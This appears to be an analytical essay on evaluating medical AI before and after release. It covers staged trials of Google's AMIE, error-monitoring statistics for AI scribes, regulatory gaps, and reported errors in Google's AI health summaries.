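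Even a large trial may miss rare harms. If standard care seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000 and the AI doubles that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital can learn from a trial of a few thousand patients whether the tool saves time, and perhaps whether diagnoses improve, but the search for rare harms has to continue after release.

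### Does the evidence carry over to the next model?

Testing in stages assumes that the system stays much the same from one stage to the next. That is a fair assumption for a drug, because the molecule doesn't change, but AMIE has changed at nearly every step. The version that interviewed actors in the early simulations had extra training on simulated medical conversations. The Boston version was a general Gemini model with no medical fine-tuning, working from detailed instructions for each phase of the chat.

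Partway through the Boston study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow after 50 conversations. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance, and they may well have been right. But the study contains about 50 conversations with each model, and no stops in 50 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 6% for either model.

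The system in the Included Health trial will differ again. Schaekermann and Chen write that it draws on AMIE and two other research projects, one on finding health information and one called the Personal Health Agent, which interprets data from wearable devices. In October, Diaz reported that a Google health agent beat Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries (*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, 2026). This seems to be the Personal Health Agent. If so, the safety gaps deserve attention before the trial expands, although the trial's system may not share them.

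Some of the evidence should still apply after a change of model, because it is about people and clinics. The Boston study showed that patients will talk to a chatbot before a visit, that many need help logging in, and that doctors don't always see the transcript. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned, they had not had a chance to read it. Error rates are much less likely to carry over, since in the note-writing experiments changing the workflow multiplied the errors even with the same model. A newer model may also be better on average but worse on some rare, dangerous kind of case.

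A practical approach is to repeat the cheap stages of testing for every version and the expensive ones after a large change. Google seems to do something like this. Palepu's *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (August 2026) describes a return to simulated consultations when Google gave AMIE live video. Developers can also run a new model on old transcripts, but the patient in a transcript answers the old model's questions, and the new model might have asked different ones. At least some retesting of a conversational system therefore has to involve live conversations.

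### The cost of waiting

Retesting takes time, and delay can harm people too. Howell takes that harm seriously. He told The Doctor's Art that 4.5 billion people lack access to essential health services, and that he hopes AI might extend care as nurse practitioners and physician assistants have done. For someone who can't see a doctor at all, AI should be compared with having no care.

Tyler Johnson, one of the interview's hosts, asked Howell whether it would be unethical to treat emergency patients without a bot if repeated trials showed that they lived longer when a bot saw them first. "Wouldn't that be a lovely problem to have?" Howell replied, adding that medicine was a long way from being able to run such a study. He compared the question to using ultrasound to place central lines, which are tubes into a large vein. He had put in more than 100 by feel before compelling evidence showed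 that ultrasound guidance was better. He would now find it hard to defend working without ultrasound when a machine was available.

Howell accepts that good evidence can create a duty to use AI, but that leaves open what to do before the evidence arrives, when delay can cause harm. Another of his ultrasound stories complicates his position. He had written a full ethics application for a randomized trial of ultrasound in draining fluid from around the lungs, but said that after a few procedures with it, it was hard to go back to working without it. He was probably right about ultrasound, but he had the same feeling he warns about, that something is obviously correct.

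The case against waiting depends on whether the tool does more good than harm, and early studies can't settle that. As an invented example, suppose a service has a million conversations a year, and the AI prevents two serious harms in every 10,000 conversations and causes one. Delaying it by a year would then mean 100 more people are seriously harmed. If those rates are reversed, launching a year early would harm 100 more people than waiting. In either case, a study of 100 patients would very probably finish without being stopped.

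Staging is a partial answer, because it lets some patients benefit while the risk is still small, and it can speed up when results are good. It is better than keeping a system in the laboratory until every doubt is gone. Holding AMIE back also doesn't keep people away from AI, since almost a quarter of the Boston participants had already asked a chatbot about their own health.

The weakness of the testing so far is who took part. Everyone in the Boston study was an established patient with an appointment within five days. Such patients lose least by waiting and are best protected from an error, because a doctor will soon see them. Someone with no doctor has more to gain from AMIE, but has nobody to notice if it is wrong. The Boston results are weak evidence of how AMIE would work for that person, and a trial among patients of a US telemedicine company may not add much.

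If the reason to hurry is that billions of people lack care, then some of the early stages of testing should take place among them, with remote physicians reviewing the chats. Clinics could receive the tool in random order, with those still waiting as the comparison group, so the trial need not permanently deny it to anyone. The rollout could stop if the first clinics did worse.

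## What should be watched after a medical AI is released, and does Google do it?

A test before release shows how a system performs with particular patients, staff and software, and all of these change. A clinic that tested a note-writing tool on routine visits may later use it for visits with interpreters. New doctors who missed the training arrive, the vendor replaces the model, and a doctor who checked every line in the first week may be skimming by the sixth month. Post-deployment surveillance is the systematic search for errors, harm and changes in performance once a system is in use.

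Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that nobody can fully understand an AI tool's effects until it is in practice. The report came out of a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*. Its 51 authors include Howell and employees of Apple, Meta and Microsoft, so the position is not Howell's alone. The group treats the user interface and training as part of the intervention, so the same software can help in one hospital and fail in another. One alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, went into use without a peer-reviewed evaluation and turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

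### Watching a note-writing tool

Hospitals buy AI scribes, note-writing tools like the one piloted at Davis, mainly to save doctors time. Angus and colleagues observe that published evaluations have mostly measured satisfaction and workflow, and not the quality of care or patients' outcomes. In other words, researchers have mostly checked whether the tool does what its buyers wanted. Balancing measures would look for harm elsewhere:

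| Possible harm | What a clinic could count |
|---|---|
| Errors get into the record | Signed notes that contain an error, checked against the recording |
| Notes become longer | Words per note, and the time colleagues spend reading them |
| Doctors rely too much on the draft | Planted errors that doctors correct before signing |
| Managers fill the saved time with more visits | Patients per session, and work done after hours |

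Checking signed notes as well as drafts is important because signed notes can get worse even when the software improves. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and doctors catch 80% of them, so 2% of signed notes are wrong. If a better model halves the draft errors to 5%, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only 40%, then 3% of signed notes are wrong. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a familiar problem called automation bias, which means favoring a machine's suggestion and overlooking information that contradicts it. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors in drafts, provided the software removes any the doctor misses before the note is filed.

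Longer notes move work from one person to another. If a doctor saves two minutes writing a note but four colleagues each spend 30 more seconds reading it, the clinic saves no time. The last row of the table comes from a warning by Angus and colleagues that managers may ask doctors to use the saved time to see more patients, which could also cause burnout.

### Telling a real change from chance

Error counts go up and down from week to week even when nothing has changed. To avoid reacting to this noise, quality departments plot each week's result on a control chart, which shows the usual average and limits that chance alone will rarely cross.

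Suppose a health system checks 200 randomly chosen notes a week and usually finds an error in 5% of them (this example is not Howell's). The standard deviation of the weekly rate is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200, or about 1.5 percentage points. The "three-sigma" limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, are about 0.4% and 9.6%. An ordinary week has about 10 faulty notes. A week with none, or with 20 or more, falls outside the limits and signals a change on the chart.

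Chance alone produces 14 or more faulty notes about one week in eight, though a week like that might alarm a manager. With these limits, the chart gives a false alarm only about once in seven years. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, the chart would have about a 90% chance of signaling within three weeks.

Smaller changes take much longer to show. If the rate rose from 5% to 7%, the chart would take about 14 weeks on average to signal, and by then a health system writing 5,000 notes a week would have produced more than 1,400 extra faulty ones. So quality departments also look for runs, such as eight weeks in a row above 5%. That would be suspicious even if each week was within the limits, because the chance of it happening in any given eight weeks is under 1 in 1,000 if nothing has changed.

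This kind of chart is poor at detecting rare, severe harm. If an update tripled the error rate in the earlier example, where a tool reverses an allergy in 1 note per 1,000, the weekly sample would gain less than half a faulty note on average, and the chart doesn't measure severity. It can also miss harm to a small group. If 10 of the 200 notes come from visits with an interpreter, and their error rate jumps from 5% to 40%, the overall rate rises only to about 7%.

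A health system therefore needs other checks. Software can compare the allergies in every note with the patient's allergy list, and staff can investigate a single severe error without waiting for a trend. Small groups need their own charts and larger samples. The basic chart isn't expensive. It would cost £1,000 a week at £5 a note, the reviewers' fee in the note-writing study described earlier.

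### Who is responsible for looking?

Even a good error chart doesn't show whether patients are better off. Angus and colleagues point out that the monitoring standards proposed so far cover safety and compliance with procedures, but none explains how to tell whether a tool improves health across settings and over time. They suggest that hospitals introduce tools to groups of clinics in random order, or use an interrupted time series, as Howell's rapid response study did.

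Few hospitals could do this alone. The report quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. The group proposes a national network that would let researchers study data from many health systems together while each system keeps its own patient data. The network would have to record how staff use each tool and what happens to patients. One program it could follow is Sentinel, which monitors drug safety with FDA support. The network would need federal money, and the group cites as a precedent a $35 billion program that led more than 97% of health systems to adopt electronic records within a decade.

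Many tools also fall outside the FDA's authority. The agency has cleared more than 1,200 AI devices, mostly for medical imaging, but US law exempts administrative software, general wellness products and some tools that support clinical decisions. There are more than 350,000 mobile health apps, many of which use AI, and companies can often label them as low-risk wellness tools. The Federal Trade Commission polices their privacy and advertising, but this is much narrower than checking whether they harm anyone. Proper evaluation is also hard. Investigators had to enroll more than 400,000 people to find out whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat.

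Howell's own advice to regulators is more general. In Hagen's *Q&A*, a 2023 MobiHealthNews interview, he called AI "too important not to regulate and regulate well" and said good regulation would speed up innovation. He favored a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology sets common standards and health agencies adapt them. He wanted to keep existing laws that work, such as the US health privacy law, and thought it important to be open about AI's strengths and weaknesses. His main worry was that rules would differ between states or countries.

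Howell said he was not an expert in regulatory design and was passing on what Google colleagues had told him, so this is close to a company position. It suits Google, which would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, but the worry is reasonable, and Angus and colleagues share it. The interview did not cover monitoring after release.

Howell has published very little under his own name about monitoring medical AI after release. He has urged people to look for unintended effects, but has not specified which measures to track, how many outputs to sample, or what result should stop a product. He reviewed a 2024 report on AI by the Lucian Leape Institute, a US patient safety group, but that does not mean he wrote or endorsed it.

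### What Google has disclosed

The 17% figure that Diaz reported does come from a study of Google's Personal Health Agent, *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The system divides its work among three LLM-based agents. One analyzes data from wearable devices, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches the user. Howell is not an author.

The 17% comes from a single test of the medical agent, which wrote health summaries for 30 people from their questionnaires, wearable data and blood tests. Five clinicians judged that 83% had little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate-to-severe harm. These percentages are presumably shares of the clinicians' individual ratings, since 2% of 30 summaries is less than one. Nobody acted on the summaries, so the test did not measure actual harm. The clinicians also rated 65%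 of the summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% for Gemini without the added tools.

Coaching experts saw an advantage over plain Gemini about three times as large as users did (10.2% compared with 3.5%). Users may therefore not notice quality differences that experts consider important, so a company that relied on user ratings and complaints could miss unsafe advice.

The agent is a research prototype, so there is no post-release monitoring to disclose. For future versions, Heydari and colleagues propose software that spots high-risk questions and either refuses them or hands the user over to a clinician, with tests for false reassurance. They measured the quality of short conversations, not whether anyone's health improved. They also used an older generation of Gemini, so the rates of potential harm may not apply to Google's current products.

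On November 10, Google Cloud announced Gemini for healthcare, a product for hospitals and insurers. It combines a patient's records into one summary, flags conflicts between them, and prepares and reviews prior authorizations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it is available only in preview, which is at least a form of staged release. *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the software cites a source for each finding and can read patient records but not change them. *Introducing Gemini for healthcare* (Kurian, 2026) also promises human oversight.

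These controls are sensible, but they are not surveillance, because none of them counts errors. Citations help clinicians check the facts in a summary, but they are less help with omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The preview is less than a month old, so it would be unreasonable to expect published results yet, but a hospital that joins should still ask Google for error counts and start counting errors itself.

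Prior authorizations need a balancing measure too. The first customers include hospitals and insurers. If hospitals file requests faster and insurers review them faster, both may have less paperwork while patients wait just as long or get more refusals. Angus and colleagues found no studies of whether insurers' AI tools had changed denial rates, so hospitals should track denials and delays to treatment from the start.

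### Health answers in Google Search

The best-documented failures are in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that searches for the normal range of liver blood tests returned numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026), people could therefore wrongly conclude that their results were healthy. Another summary listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Search Engine Journal quotes the head of information at Mind, a British mental health charity, as saying that some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice."

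Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the results it had reviewed linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, according to Travel Tomorrow. It then removed the summaries for specific phrases the investigation had flagged, but not for all health searches, Android Authority reports. The company would not comment on individual removals and said it focuses on broad improvements.

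Although a cropped screenshot can hide a caveat, linking to a good source doesn't fix a summary that omits the source's qualifications, and many readers will stop at the summary. The warnings also don't help much if people don't see them. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny that its disclaimers are missing when users first see medical advice, or that they appear below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Removing an answer for particular phrases is a reasonable emergency measure, but someone who words the question differently may still get it.

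An outside audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that one in nine factual claims had no support in the cited sources, according to Petrova (2026) in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. The audit was not specific to health, and an unsupported claim can still be true. Google does not appear to publish a comparable figure for its health answers.

Outsiders have little chance of measuring harm. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never knew what the chatbot had told him. A doctor's bad advice is usually noted in the chart, and a harmful drug can lead to an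 adverse-event report. A bad AI answer leaves no record outside the company, and a person it wrongly reassures may never connect it with a late diagnosis.

As a result, the public learns of failures mainly through journalists and annoyed customers, whose reports can show that errors occur but not how often. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, is based on press coverage. TechRadar's *'It is full of incorrect nutrition facts'* reports complaints from Fitbit users about the food tracking in Google's health app. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, sees value in the app's newer features but finds it unclear how well they work.

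### Careful research, fast release

Critics can contrast Google's caution with AMIE, where a physician watched each of the first 100 conversations with real patients, with the release of its consumer AI, which reached the public within months. Howell said in the 2023 interview that the Bard chatbot and AI search had not launched when the year began but were live in more than 100 countries by December. He was describing the pace of progress, but that schedule left Google little time to learn from one group of users before adding the next. Google also profits from these products while deciding how much to reveal about their errors. Howell shares that conflict of interest through his salary and Alphabet stock, although his role is advisory and he may not have the final say on a launch.

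The best reply is that information products carry different risks and come under different rules. AMIE questions a patient and suggests diagnoses, while a search summary answers a question and offers links. People found bad medical advice online long before AI, so a summary should be compared with an ordinary page of search results rather than with a doctor. Delay would also have drawbacks. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may be the only affordable source of medical advice for some people, and cite a survey in which 65% of those who used AI for health advice said speed was a major reason.

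This reply justifies lighter testing before release for most questions, like a search for cold remedies, which no physician needs to supervise. The reply is much weaker when people are likely to act on the answer, such as when they ask whether a test result is normal. The legal distinction doesn't settle how much testing a product needs, because it determines who must approve the product, not how much harm it can do. Even a low error rate can produce many dangerous answers when a product is widely used. To take invented numbers, if a search engine gave 50 million health answers a day and 1 in 100,000 was dangerously wrong, it would give 500 dangerous answers a day.

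Lighter testing before release is also a reason for closer monitoring afterwards. Google is unusually well placed to monitor because it already has the questions and the answers. It could have clinicians grade a random sample of health answers every week, with extra samples of high-risk topics, and publish the results with severe errors listed separately. It may already do some of this internally, in which case publishing the results would take little extra work. But DeVerna and colleagues are right that a company reporting on itself also decides what counts as harm, so independent researchers should be able to draw and grade their own samples.
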